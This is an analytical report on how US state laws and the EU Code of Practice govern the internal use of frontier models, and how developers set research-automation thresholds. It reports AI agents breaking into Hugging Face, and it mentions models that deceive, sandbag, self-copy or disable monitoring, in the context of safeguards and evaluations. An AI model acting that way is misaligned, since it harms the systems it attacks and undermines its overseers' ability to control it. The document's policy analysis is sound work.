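Under Measure 7.5, the report must help the AI Office understand whether the model materially changes the wider landscape of systemic risk. Examples include much more efficient model designs, new ways of improving capabilities, and training techniques that make it easier to spread a training run across many sites. The company must report such a technique whether an employee or a model discovered it. The examples don't include a large rise in the share of research that AI does, although this could change the risks more than any single technique. Since the list is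 not exhaustive, a signatory should arguably report such a rise too.

None of these measures requires figures, so a company could write that it uses the model "for coding and research" without telling the AI Office whether the model did 5% of the work or 60%. The Code is much more specific about safety tests, for which signatories must provide at least five random samples of a model's inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. The AI Office could ask for similar evidence about research use, but the company doesn't have to volunteer it.

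A model that a company never releases doesn't need its own Model Report if the EU AI Act doesn't cover it. It may still appear in the report on a successor, because the signatory has to explain how it developed the successor.

### Five months in-house, month by month

A hypothetical company earned $2 billion last year, has signed the Code's safety chapter, and has offices in California, New York and Paris. In January 2027 it finishes training a new frontier model and gives it to its researchers. The model does research for five months, helps train its successor, and goes on sale on 1 June. The table assumes that the company reports to both states at the end of each quarter.

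| Month | What happens | California and New York | EU Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | Researchers start using the model | Follow the framework when deciding on extensive internal use; in New York, also have a disclosure statement on file | Run lighter tests at the chosen trigger points; use the model only if the risks are acceptable |
| February | The model runs experiments day and night | Keep following the framework; report any critical safety incident | Keep assessing risks; report any serious incident |
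| March | The model writes training code for its successor | Send each state a summary of any internal-use risk assessment | Notify the Commission once the company knows that the successor will pass the Act's computing threshold |
| April | The successor's training begins, using a cheaper technique that the model discovered | No new document due | Begin lighter tests of the successor; keep details of the technique for the Model Report |
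| May | The company prepares the release | No new document due | Complete the full risk assessment; confirm the framework by 18 May at the latest |
| June | The model goes on sale | Publish the transparency report by 1 June; send the next summaries at the end of the month | Give the AI Office the Model Report by 1 June |

The states could hear about the model at the end of March, two months before the public. If the company had chosen to report to California every six months, the first summary would arrive at the end of June, four weeks after customers started using the model.

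If the AI Office considers the company to be acting in good faith, it can let the company deliver the full Model Report up to 15 business days late, which here means by 22 June. The interim report must explain why the risks are acceptable and describe changes to the wider risk landscape, but it can leave out how the company used the model in research and what the company plans for the next six months.

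However, the AI Office might learn about the in-house model earlier, from a report on a different model. Signatories must update the reports on their most capable released models at least every six months, with some exceptions, such as when the model hasn't changed. If the company had released its previous model in October 2026, an update in April 2027 would have to describe how the company planned to use other AI models in further development, and these might include the in-house model.

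A company with $100 million in revenue would have far fewer duties under the state laws and would not need a framework or summaries. Unless a critical safety incident occurred, it would have no duties under them until 1 June, when it would have to publish a short report with basic facts such as the model's release date, languages and intended uses. The EU has no such revenue test, though smaller companies can comply in simpler ways. A large company that hadn't signed the Code would still have to comply with the AI Act itself.

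### The first summaries in California

Little is publicly known about how the summaries have worked so far. A developer on the default schedule would have sent its first summary around the end of March 2026 and its third around the end of September. Cal OES accepts the summaries through the same secure portal as incident reports. The law does not require Cal OES to publish how many it has received, who sent them or which schedules the companies have chosen, and the agency's annual report has to cover only critical safety incidents.

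The attack on Hugging Face would have been a good test of the system, since it began inside OpenAI and the models involved included an unreleased one. OpenAI had noticed irregular activity in May, and on the default schedule a summary would have been due around the end of June, shortly before the attack. The summaries are confidential, so outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI sent one then or whether it contained any warning.

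In August, OpenAI proposed strengthening SB 53 in ways that would cover the period before release more directly. According to Quiroz-Gutierrez, OpenAI wants the law to require developers to monitor new models during training and evaluation for serious incidents, such as a model breaking into computer systems, and to have stronger cybersecurity throughout development. Monitoring would record what a model did, whereas a summary gives the state only the company's judgment of the risk. Monitoring would not necessarily show how much of the company's research the model was doing.

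Monitoring would also be expensive. OpenAI reports that its new safeguards have caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", and in 2025 it warned Governor Newsom that young companies often can't absorb the costs of compliance. California could avoid most of that problem by requiring monitoring only from large frontier developers, as it already does with frameworks and summaries. But the start-up with $100 million in revenue could still automate its research without telling the state anything before release.

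## Who sets the thresholds, and who can challenge them?

Under all three sets of rules, developers set their own thresholds for research automation and may choose not to set any. The EU's AI Office can object that a signatory's threshold is too high. The attorneys general of California and New York can generally act only if a company breaks its own framework, leaves out a subject the framework must cover, or misleads the public.

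### What each text asks for

California's law, as reproduced by AGORA, lists ten subjects that a developer's framework must cover. One is "defining and assessing thresholds used by the large frontier developer" to identify models whose capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk. The law therefore leaves the choice of thresholds to the developer. Because the framework must describe only how the developer "approaches" this subject, a company could argue that it has to explain how it arrives at its thresholds but not publish them.

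That argument is harder to make in New York, where the New York State Senate's text requires the company to explain "in detail" how it "handles" this. But that wording affects how much the company must explain, not how strict its threshold must be. Both states also let companies redact their frameworks to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. A company might remove the test score at which a threshold applies because the score would show rivals how capable its models are. The company would have to describe and justify the redaction as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full text for five years.

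Neither law requires a threshold for research automation, and a company that sees no catastrophic risk in faster research can leave it out.

The Code requires more. Under Measure 4.1, in the Future of Life Institute's edition, a signatory must define risk tiers for loss of control and the three other specified risks. It can use other criteria only for risks it has identified itself, and only if tiers don't suit them. The tiers must be measurable and based on what the model can do, though they may also reflect its tendencies or estimates of risk. At least one tier must be higher than any the model has reached.

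The company must also explain why applying these tiers keeps the risk acceptable. Its decision must include a safety margin for capabilities that improve after the assessment, tests that understate what the model can do, and safeguards that someone disables or gets around.

Under Measure 4.2 of the Code, a signatory may continue to develop, sell or use a model only if it has determined that the risks are acceptable. If the risks are unacceptable, or foreseeably soon will be, it must take measures such as withdrawing the model or adding safeguards, and then reassess the risks before continuing. The state laws have no such rule. They require a developer to apply the mitigations in its framework, but the framework doesn't have to include stopping.

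A signatory to the EU Code can still base its loss-of-control tiers on other abilities, such as self-copying or disabling monitoring, and leave out research automation. None of the three texts specifies how much research AI must do, or how much faster the research must go, before a company has to act.

### Two companies with different thresholds

Suppose two large frontier developers have both signed the Code's safety chapter. One company's framework commits it to tightening security and pausing the training of larger models once AI doubles the pace of its research, while the other's requires the same steps only once AI has replaced its entire research staff. In March 2027, AI makes research at both companies two and a half times as fast as it would otherwise be, and neither company takes any action.

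| Rules | Early company (acts at double speed) | Late company (acts at full replacement) |
|---|---|---|
| California | The threshold complies, but doing nothing breaks the framework | The threshold complies, and doing nothing breaks no promise |
| New York | Same as in California | Same as in California, if the framework explains the threshold in detail |
| EU Code | The threshold can comply once the company defines it by capabilities, but doing nothing breaks the framework | The threshold is hard to justify, whatever the company does |

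In both states, the company with the early threshold runs the greater legal risk, although it made the more cautious promise. Its threshold is hard to measure because engineers can disagree about how fast the research would have gone without AI, so it could break its framework by honest mistake. The attorney general could then sue it without showing that anyone was harmed. The company with the late threshold can simply check its payroll, because it hasn't reached the threshold while it still employs any researchers.

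A company that sets a high threshold still faces some legal risk in the United States. If its own assessments showed that a model doing most of the company's research could cause mass harm, a public statement that it had the risk under control might be materially misleading. The state could also argue that such a high threshold can't be used to "identify and assess" dangerous capabilities. This argument seems weaker because the statutes refer to whatever thresholds the developer uses.

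Under the Code, the threshold itself is a more serious problem for the company that sets it late. That company must explain why a model that does 95% of its research poses an acceptable risk, and allow a margin in case a little more training raises that share to 100%. It might be able to do so if it had stricter tiers for something else, such as the ability to evade monitoring. Without them, its framework would probably fall short of Measure 4.1.

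Both companies would have to reword their thresholds for the EU, because the pace of research and the number of staff depend on budgets and management as well as on the model. The early company would also need a new, higher tier, since its model has already crossed its only one. If neither company acts, both face legal risk in the EU. If both keep their promises, the early company is fairly safe there, but the late company may still be at risk.

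### Do the laws reward weak promises?

The example suggests that a company that wants to avoid trouble in California should promise less. Gallagher makes this argument for the Midas Project in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* and predicts that companies writing their own rules will converge on the weakest ones.

Gallagher's best evidence comes from Anthropic, which already had a detailed Responsible Scaling Policy. Just before the law took effect, Anthropic published a separate and much thinner Frontier Compliance Framework to comply with it. According to Gallagher, this framework defines risk tiers but attaches no binding mitigations to them, while the detailed commitments remain in the voluntary policy. OpenAI has a similar pair of documents, its governance framework and its Preparedness Framework.

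Another of Gallagher's examples is weaker evidence about the law. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause development if it could not meet its safety thresholds. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, said the policy had created "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that models lacked the relevant capabilities. But Anthropic's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, blamed competitors who were "blazing ahead", and the company would have faced those competitors even without SB 53.

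Gallagher also considers SB 53's maximum penalty of $1 million per violation too small to deter companies of this size. If so, it is probably also too small to explain why they would weaken their promises. The law may still give companies some reason to promise less, because a proven breach could damage a company's reputation or help others sue it, but competition seems to be the stronger reason.

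Publication gives companies a reason to promise more. The company with the later threshold would have to defend it to customers, journalists and its own staff, who could compare it with the other company's. Gallagher could criticise Anthropic's compliance framework only because it was public. The effect of this pressure depends on whether enough of these people care, and a company with few serious competitors can probably ignore them.

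Both state laws require a company to publish and justify a changed framework within 30 days of the change. This makes it harder to loosen a threshold quietly, but the company can make the change before publishing it, and neither law sets a standard for the justification. The early company could adopt the late company's threshold on 1 March, release a new model on 2 March, and publish the change on 31 March, explaining that its rivals were less strict. Until then, the public would be judging the model by an outdated framework.

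The Code is stricter about changes. Signatories must record how and why they changed the framework, and give the AI Office the unredacted new version within five business days of confirming it. The new version must still be state of the art.

Both state laws ban misleading statements about how a company manages catastrophic risk, wherever the company makes them. A company therefore can't entirely escape its voluntary promises by keeping them out of its legal framework. If it falsely claims to follow them, the claim may be unlawful, unless it was made in good faith and was reasonable in the circumstances. However, the ban doesn't prevent a company from making a weak promise and describing it accurately.

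The Code's state-of-the-art standard is the best answer to the problem because it applies to what a company promises. The glossary defines "state of the art" as the forefront of relevant research, governance and technology, which goes beyond "best practice", or what providers accept among themselves. If every company raised its threshold to full replacement, best practice would weaken, but the state of the art wouldn't necessarily, because outside research that supported an earlier threshold would still count. People disagree about where that forefront is for research automation, though, and a company could use the disagreement in its defence.

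Signatories must also review their frameworks at least every 12 months, and sooner if they have reasonable grounds to think a framework is no longer adequate. The Code's first example of such grounds is a material change in how the company develops models, if this could foreseeably make the risks unacceptable. A sharp increase in research automation fits that description well. In the review, companies must list and explain any times they failed to follow their framework. The state laws also require an annual review, but not a list of failures.

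### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public accusation that a company had broken its own framework came five weeks after SB 53 took effect. It concerned GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI released in early February 2026. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the model's safety report, treats it as OpenAI's first model with "High" cybersecurity capability under the company's Preparedness Framework. OpenAI wasn't certain that the model had reached this level, but its tests couldn't rule it out.

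The Midas Project alleged that the High rating required special safeguards against a model that deceives the company, sabotages safety research or hides its abilities. OpenAI did not appear to have put them in place before release, so the group argued that it had broken both its framework and the law. Nolan (2026) reported the allegation and the company's reply in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*.

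OpenAI replied that the safeguards are necessary only when High cyber capability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. OpenAI conceded in the system card that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and could suggest that High cyber capability alone was enough. A spokesperson told Nolan that the model had not shown long-range autonomy in substitute tests, that internal experts agreed, and that OpenAI was confident it had complied with SB 53. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI safety advocacy group, read the same documents and saw no ambiguity.

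The system card contains some evidence against OpenAI. The company admits that it had no robust tests or threshold for long-range autonomy. It also reports that the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation saw the model still making progress on difficult cyber tasks after tens of hours. This makes a confident denial of long-range autonomy harder to accept, though it doesn't prove the model was autonomous, because the testers may have been guiding it.

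OpenAI also acknowledges that its monitoring of internal use would not have been adequate for the formal safeguards report on internal deployment. It checked the model's activity only afterwards, so it could not prevent harm. Since OpenAI hardly claims to have met the stricter version of the requirement, the legal question is mainly what the framework required.

California's attorney general would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, and no ruling or penalty on the allegation is publicly known. Good faith might not protect OpenAI in court, because SB 53 excuses misleading statements that were reasonable and made in good faith but has no such exception for a company that fails to follow its framework. An honest misreading could still reduce the penalty, which depends on the severity of the violation. OpenAI promised to clarify its intended meaning in future versions of the framework,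 but that wouldn't undo any breach of the old one.

The dispute returned in July, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, argued that models that had worked alone for days clearly had long-range autonomy, and asked where the safeguards were. *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has* (Nolan, 2026) reports that several experts also thought the models had reached the framework's "Critical" level. OpenAI had promised to halt further development at that level until it had specified adequate safeguards and security controls.

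OpenAI didn't answer Nolan's question about whether the models were Critical, and said it was conducting a review. Johnston accepted that the wording could be disputed, because one definition of Critical refers to unknown software flaws "of all severity levels" and the flaws used in the attack might not have been severe enough.

By July, California would also have had to consider which of OpenAI's documents was binding. The promise to halt development was in the Preparedness Framework, but in May OpenAI had named a different document, its governance framework, as its framework for SB 53. The state would have had to show either that the governance framework incorporated the promise or that OpenAI had misled the public about keeping it.

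A threshold for research automation could easily lead to the same kind of argument. If the early company's staff measured a speed-up of 2.2 times but its managers said "research" excluded routine coding, outsiders would have little evidence to decide who was right.

### Penalties and powers

New York's maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation, the same as California's, but $3 million for each later one. As in California, only the attorney general can sue for these penalties, and New York's law expressly gives private citizens no right to sue over violations. Neither law explains how to count violations. If the early company ignored its threshold for 100 days while using three models, the state could perhaps claim one violation, three or a hundred.

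Both laws' main penalty provisions apply only to large frontier developers, though smaller frontier developers also have some duties. California might still sue a smaller company under its Unfair Competition Law, which it has used against OpenAI.

Outsiders can complain to an attorney general, but they usually can't see whether a company has reached its threshold, while employees often can. In California, but not in New York, whistleblower rules would protect a researcher on the early company's safety team who told the attorney general that managers had ignored the measured speed-up.

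New York's new office could use its rule-making power to add reporting or publication requirements, such as requiring companies to send it their frameworks. It could probably also require each framework to state whether the company has a threshold for research automation and how the company measures it. A rule that set the threshold would be easier to challenge in court, because the statute refers to thresholds that the developer uses.

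The EU can impose much larger penalties. Since 2 August 2026, Article 101 of the AI Act has allowed the Commission to fine a provider of general-purpose AI models up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can fine a provider for breaking the Act intentionally or negligently, or for refusing to give it information or access to a model. For a company with a turnover of $20 billion, the maximum is $600 million.

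The Commission can also evaluate a model itself. If the evaluation raises serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk, the Commission can require the company to reduce the risk, whatever tier it has chosen. It can also restrict or recall the model if necessary. The Commission could therefore order a company whose chosen tier applies only once AI has replaced its staff to add safeguards long before then.

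The Commission can fine a company for breaking the AI Act, but not for breaking the Code. If a signatory's tiers are too weak, the Commission would still have to show that the company had failed its duty under Article 55 to assess and mitigate systemic risks. The company could reply that it had met the duty in another way, and could ask the EU's Court of Justice to cancel or reduce the fine. Under the Act, the scientific panel can also alert the AI Office to dangerous models, and companies that build products on a model can lodge complaints about its provider.

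### What auditors will check in Illinois

Illinois has adopted the system that California and New York use and added outside auditors. Governor JB Pritzker signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act on 6 July 2026, after the House passed it by 110 votes to 0 and the Senate by 52 to 5, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). The act defines catastrophic risk almost exactly as the other two states do, and its penalties match New York's, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the duties to publish a framework and undergo audits begin a year later.

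From 2028, each large frontier developer must hire an independent auditor every year. The auditor checks whether the company has substantially complied with the act and assesses its internal controls. The auditor's report must describe every deviation and recommend improvements (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). Within 30 days of receiving it, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the report to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general.

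These audits test compliance, not whether the thresholds are sensible. An auditor would probably find that the late company had complied after confirming that it had a threshold, had described it and still employed researchers. The early company, which made the stricter promise, would again face the harder test, because the auditor would have to examine how staff measured the pace of research and what managers did when it doubled.

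An audit could still have helped in the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute, because an independent auditor would have had to decide what OpenAI's framework required. But an annual audit might come months after a model's release, when the company has already used the model to develop others.

The law firm Cooley describes AI audits more broadly, as involving judgments about catastrophic risk and about whether safeguards work. Illinois auditors must have technical expertise in the safety of frontier models, so some may well recommend a lower threshold. Levi and colleagues describe penalties for failures such as skipping the audit, but they don't mention any for rejecting the auditor's advice.

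Gallagher objects that auditing a company against weak standards achieves little, and expects Anthropic would pass an audit against its own compliance framework. She prefers the American system for financial accounts, in which an expert body outside the audited companies writes the standards under the oversight of a federal regulator.

A federal bill from July 2026 would let outsiders judge the framework itself. Verifiers licensed by the federal government would assess whether a very large developer's framework and safeguards "achieve acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Frontier Act Section by Section* (2026). A company that set its threshold at the point where AI had replaced its whole research staff would have to persuade the verifier that waiting that long was safe enough. Penalties could reach $1 million per violation per day.

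## What thresholds for research automation have developers set?

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Amazon and Microsoft have each set a threshold for research automation. The frameworks that Meta and xAI published in 2025 have none. In November 2026, Anthropic announced that it had met its threshold, which commits it to more security work, monitoring and reporting, but not to a pause.

### Anthropic's two tests

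Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 8 July 2026 and remained current on 2 December. Its "automated R&D" threshold concerns AI systems that can fully automate or dramatically accelerate the work of large, top-tier research teams. In principle, the threshold applies to any field where very fast progress could threaten international security, such as energy, robotics or weapons. For now, Anthropic assesses only AI research, because models are probably strongest there, the field is easier to test, and faster AI research could quickly lead to the other dangers.

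Anthropic will consider the threshold met if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost (within a factor of five), or if AI progress becomes twice as fast, probably because of research automation.

For the speed test to be met, Anthropic must "observe or expect" a doubling in the rate of progress in overall AI capabilities. It compares this rate with both the rate it would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest rate it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models. It must also be plausible that automation, rather than extra staff or computing power, accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, so that progress seems likely to speed up further if the trend continues.

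Doubling the rate of progress means making two years' progress in one. Anthropic gives the example of a normal year in which computing power triples and algorithms become three times as efficient, for a combined ninefold gain. Gains multiply from year to year, so to meet the test a company would have to achieve an 81-fold gain in one year, not an 18-fold gain.

Once it meets the threshold, Anthropic plans to:

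- complete ambitious research projects on security against the world's best-resourced attackers
- log all critical AI development activity and use AI to search the logs for problems, including suspicious behaviour by staff or models
- test Claude's alignment systematically, partly by examining the model's internal workings
- become better at finding ways around its own safeguards than the outsiders in its bug bounty programmes
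- publish its progress in reports that at least one independent expert reviews

Anthropic also recommends much stricter standards for every frontier developer at this point. A developer should make a strong argument that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe by themselves. It should also show that neither a state-backed thief nor a malicious insider, even the chief executive, could do much more harm by using them. Anthropic commits to meeting these standards only in certain scenarios, when it can be confident that other relevant developers are doing the same.

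All of this is in Anthropic's voluntary policy, so California would find it harder to enforce than the promises in the company's Frontier Compliance Framework.

### OpenAI's High and Critical levels

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two levels for "AI self-improvement". A model reaches High if its effect is like giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with how those researchers worked in 2024. OpenAI must then protect the model with security controls that meet its High standard.

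OpenAI's Critical threshold is fully automated AI research. OpenAI would consider it reached if a model were a "superhuman" research-scientist agent, or if a model brought about a new generation of models in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024 and kept this up for several months. OpenAI's example of a generation is the step from its o1 model to o3, which would then take about four weeks. At this level, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that meet a Critical standard.

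This threshold requires far faster progress than Anthropic's. If a normal year brings a ninefold gain, a year at five times the normal pace would bring a gain of about 59,000-fold (9^5). The pace of progress at OpenAI could quadruple without the company reaching Critical on this measure.

*OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, a critique from May 2026, argues that OpenAI has not defined a superhuman research scientist or the safeguards that the Critical threshold would require. According to the critique, self-improvement was the only tracked category without an outside evaluator in the GPT-5.5 system card. Outside organisations tested the model's biological and cyber capabilities, and Apollo Research tested whether it deliberately underperformed. The critique recommends that independent bodies decide whether a model has reached a threshold, because OpenAI has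 a large commercial interest in the answer.

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI partially paused work with Astra because it could not "rule out" Critical cyber capabilities. If it treated self-improvement the same way, a "halt" might be brief and cover only part of the company's work.

### The other developers

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, updated to version 3.1 on 17 April 2026, includes "critical capability levels" for machine learning research. At these levels, a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm without further safeguards. Google DeepMind defined two of them in the September 2025 version. A model reaches the acceleration level when its use has made AI progress substantially faster than in the past, and the automation level when it can fully automate the work of any team at Google that focuses on improving AI, at roughly comparable cost.

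Before releasing a model that reaches a critical level, the company reviews a safety case, which is a structured argument that the risk is acceptable. When it announced that September version, the company extended these reviews to large-scale internal use of models that reach its advanced research levels (Google DeepMind, 2025).

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares the policies of twelve developers. Amazon's 2025 framework has a threshold for models that can replace human researchers and fully automate the development of frontier models that pose severe risks. Amazon promises not to deploy such a model without appropriate safeguards. Microsoft's 2025 framework includes AI research in a broader category, "advanced autonomy", which covers a model's ability to complete expert-level tasks alone. A model that Microsoft rates high or critical risk needs further review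 and mitigation before deployment.

Neither Meta's 2025 framework nor xAI's framework of August 2025 sets a threshold for research automation. Meta's covers cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons, while xAI's covers malicious use and loss of control.

| Developer and threshold | What the developer measures | Level | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, replacement test | Staff the models can replace | All research scientists and engineers, at a cost within a factor of five | Security research, logging, alignment tests and externally reviewed reports |
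| Anthropic, speed test | Speed of AI progress | Twice the baseline, plausibly because of automation | Same |
| OpenAI, High | Help to researchers | Like a strong mid-career engineer for every researcher | Security controls at the High standard |
| OpenAI, Critical | Research skill or speed of progress | Superhuman research scientist, or five times the 2024 pace for several months | Halt development until the company has specified Critical safeguards |
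| Google DeepMind, acceleration | Speed of AI progress | Substantially faster than in the past | Safety case review and stronger security |
| Google DeepMind, automation | Teams the model can replace | Any Google team that focuses on improving AI | Same |
| Amazon | Staff the model can replace | Full automation of frontier model development | No deployment without appropriate safeguards |
| Microsoft | Tasks the model can do | Expert-level tasks done alone, including AI research | Further review and mitigation before deployment |

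### One model under each threshold

A hypothetical company has a model that writes nearly all of its code and runs most of its experiments unaided. The model can do everything the team responsible for efficient training used to do, at about the same cost. People still choose the main research directions, and progress would slow sharply if they all left. The company now advances 2.3 times as fast as it ever did without AI, and its managers attribute most of the increase to the model.

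This would meet Anthropic's threshold through the speed test, even though the model can't replace the whole research staff. Anthropic would start or continue the work on its list, and could keep using the model to train the next one.

Under OpenAI's framework, the model would almost certainly count as High, since it gives each researcher at least as much help as a good engineer would, and OpenAI would need to secure it against theft. It would fall well short of Critical, because its 2.3-fold speedup is less than half the fivefold speedup in that threshold and it still depends on people to choose what to study. OpenAI's promise to halt therefore wouldn't apply.

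Google DeepMind would probably find that the model had reached the acceleration level, because most people would call 2.3 times the old pace "substantial". The automation level is harder to judge because "any team" could mean at least one team or every team, and the model can replace only some teams.

The model would not meet Amazon's threshold because people are still needed for the research. Under its framework, Microsoft would rate the model on how well it did on long and difficult tasks, not on how much faster the company was working. Meta and xAI have no threshold for research automation, though they might still find the model dangerous for other reasons, such as its hacking skills.

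The OpenAI and Anthropic thresholds still give different results if the company slows down. Suppose it loses half of its computing power and its pace drops to 1.6 times the old rate, while the model stays the same. The model still counts as High under OpenAI's threshold because each researcher has the same assistant. It no longer meets Anthropic's speed test unless the company expects progress to recover.

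### Has anyone crossed a threshold?

Anthropic's view changed quickly during 2026. Its February Risk Report concluded that the risk from automated research was very low. METR (2026) reviewed that part of the report and found that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion. Part of the evidence was a survey of staff who used the model. METR thought the survey showed little because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing, and because people find it hard to give well-calibrated answers to such surveys. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR did agree with the conclusion itself for Claude Opus 4.6.

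By August the evidence for acceleration was stronger. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) covered Mythos 5 and a model the company called "Model 2". Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that Model 2 appeared to be more powerful than Mythos and that Anthropic did not plan to release it. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reported that the company thought AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast.

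METR again reviewed the section, this time with access to a private version of the report and much other unpublished data. It agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but thought Anthropic might already have crossed its threshold by then (*Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026). According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 times from the private report's figures. Even so, most of the relevant researchers at both METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking Anthropic had not crossed the threshold in July.

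A figure of 1.97 is so close to two that small choices about the baseline could change whether it counts as a doubling. Anthropic's threshold also requires automation to be a plausible cause of a substantial part of the doubling. Anthropic was fairly confident that something other than AI had caused the speed-up in 2025, though it thought AI had been a key factor in sustaining the faster pace.

METR also studied the company's progress up to October. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR found capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought AI was probably responsible for most of the acceleration. The main published measure was Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one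 scale.

Outsiders can't check much of this and have to rely on METR's account. METR reports in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could speed up other AI developers. This is a reasonable concern, particularly for a company worried about a race, but it leaves a large part of the case closed to public scrutiny.

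Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, went further and argued that Anthropic appeared to have crossed its threshold already. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the investigation or see the redacted evidence. She also estimated how much faster researchers must be working for AI progress as a whole to double:

1. Progress comes from both computing power and better algorithms. If the growth in computing power doesn't speed up, algorithms must improve about two to three times as fast as before.
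2. Better algorithms require both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. If both matter equally, researchers' work must speed up by the square of that number, or about four to nine times.
3. Researchers find the easiest improvements first, so keeping up the faster pace takes more and more work. After several months, the required speed-up may be about ten times.

Cotra considers the last figure very uncertain, but Anthropic staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times. The calculation shows why Anthropic's policy distinguishes faster progress from more productive researchers. In July, Kwa (2026), another METR researcher, used the eightfold rise in merged code to estimate that coding agents alone had more than doubled the output of Anthropic's researchers. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagreed. Even if Kwa was right, an increase of that size would be much too small to double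 overall progress on Cotra's assumptions.

Anthropic announced its decision in its stock market listing documents. On 26 October it warned investors that it might notice a significant acceleration only afterwards. On 2 November it added that this had happened before, and in the same week it disclosed that it might "imminently" meet the threshold. On 10 November it said it had met the threshold. Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page.

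Anthropic based the decision on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress, rather than on what current models had done. The system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated the day before, states that this model has not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain", and does not seem close to replacing all of Anthropic's researchers. The decision is consistent with that assessment because the speed test lets the company act on a forecast.

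Acting early makes sense because benchmarks measure finished models, so a company that waits for them to show a doubling will already have done much of the faster research. But a forecast is harder for outsiders to check. Anthropic hasn't disclosed which future models it has in mind, how much acceleration it expects or when, and METR lists such forecasts among the material it couldn't share.

### After the announcement

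Anthropic told investors in a filing that it was still evaluating the implications and would publish more. It also warned that, as Claude speeds up the company's work, some processes may become difficult for any person or group to understand and control. This concern is why Anthropic plans to log everything and have AI search the logs.

The announcement also exposed an ambiguity in Anthropic's rule on external review. The policy requires a full external review when a heavily redacted Risk Report covers a "highly capable" model, defined as one that crosses the research threshold. But the company can meet the threshold through an expected doubling, possibly without any particular model crossing it, so it could argue that the rule doesn't apply yet. This would make little difference, because Anthropic's separate plan for the threshold also includes external review, and METR has already reviewed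 two of the company's reports.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes a plan to host independent evaluators from several organisations. The evaluators would have access comparable to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, and would report incidents and monitor measures such as how much research is done by AI. This could eventually give outsiders more information than the policy requires.

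The Future of Life Institute and its chair, Max Tegmark, criticised Anthropic for racing towards AI that can build itself, according to Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026). The criticism is about what the threshold leads to. On the public evidence, Anthropic seems to have applied its definition cautiously, but it never tied the definition to a promise to slow down unilaterally.

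There is less public evidence about the other developers. OpenAI's tests for self-improvement have included asking models to solve 20 real problems that had each delayed a major project at the company by at least a day. In the February 2026 system card for GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI judged that the model had not reached the High level for self-improvement. OpenAI has since announced its "automated research intern", which looks very much like the High level if every researcher has one.

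Google DeepMind has tested models on RE-Bench, a set of research engineering tasks from METR. In November 2025, the company found that Gemini 3 Pro, since superseded, had reached none of its critical levels. RE-Bench measures what a model can do in a set time, so it is more directly relevant to the automation level than to the acceleration level, which depends on how fast the company's AI development is progressing.

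### How the thresholds changed

Anthropic's thresholds used to start much lower. The May 2025 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* set one threshold at the point where a model could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher. Anthropic then had to meet its ASL-3 security standard and explain how it had reduced the risk from models with goals of their own. A higher threshold applied when AI progress doubled, and required at least the stronger ASL-4 security standard.

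The higher threshold had a fixed baseline, the average growth from 2018 to 2024 in the effective computing power behind the best models, which counts both more chips and better algorithms. Anthropic estimated this growth at about 35-fold a year, so two years' growth in one year would be 35 × 35, or roughly 1,000-fold. The July 2026 version replaces the fixed baseline with the expected rate and the fastest sustained rate without much help from AI. This makes the threshold harder to meet if progress was already faster than the old average before AI contributed much.

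The replacement test changed more. In 2025 the test was whether a model could replace one junior researcher, and by July 2026 it was whether a model could replace every research scientist and engineer at the company. A model that could do the job of any new recruit, but not of the most senior scientists, would have met the old test but not the new one. Anthropic acknowledges this gap in its current policy, writing that it may be sensible to add earlier or more easily measured thresholds with less demanding consequences.

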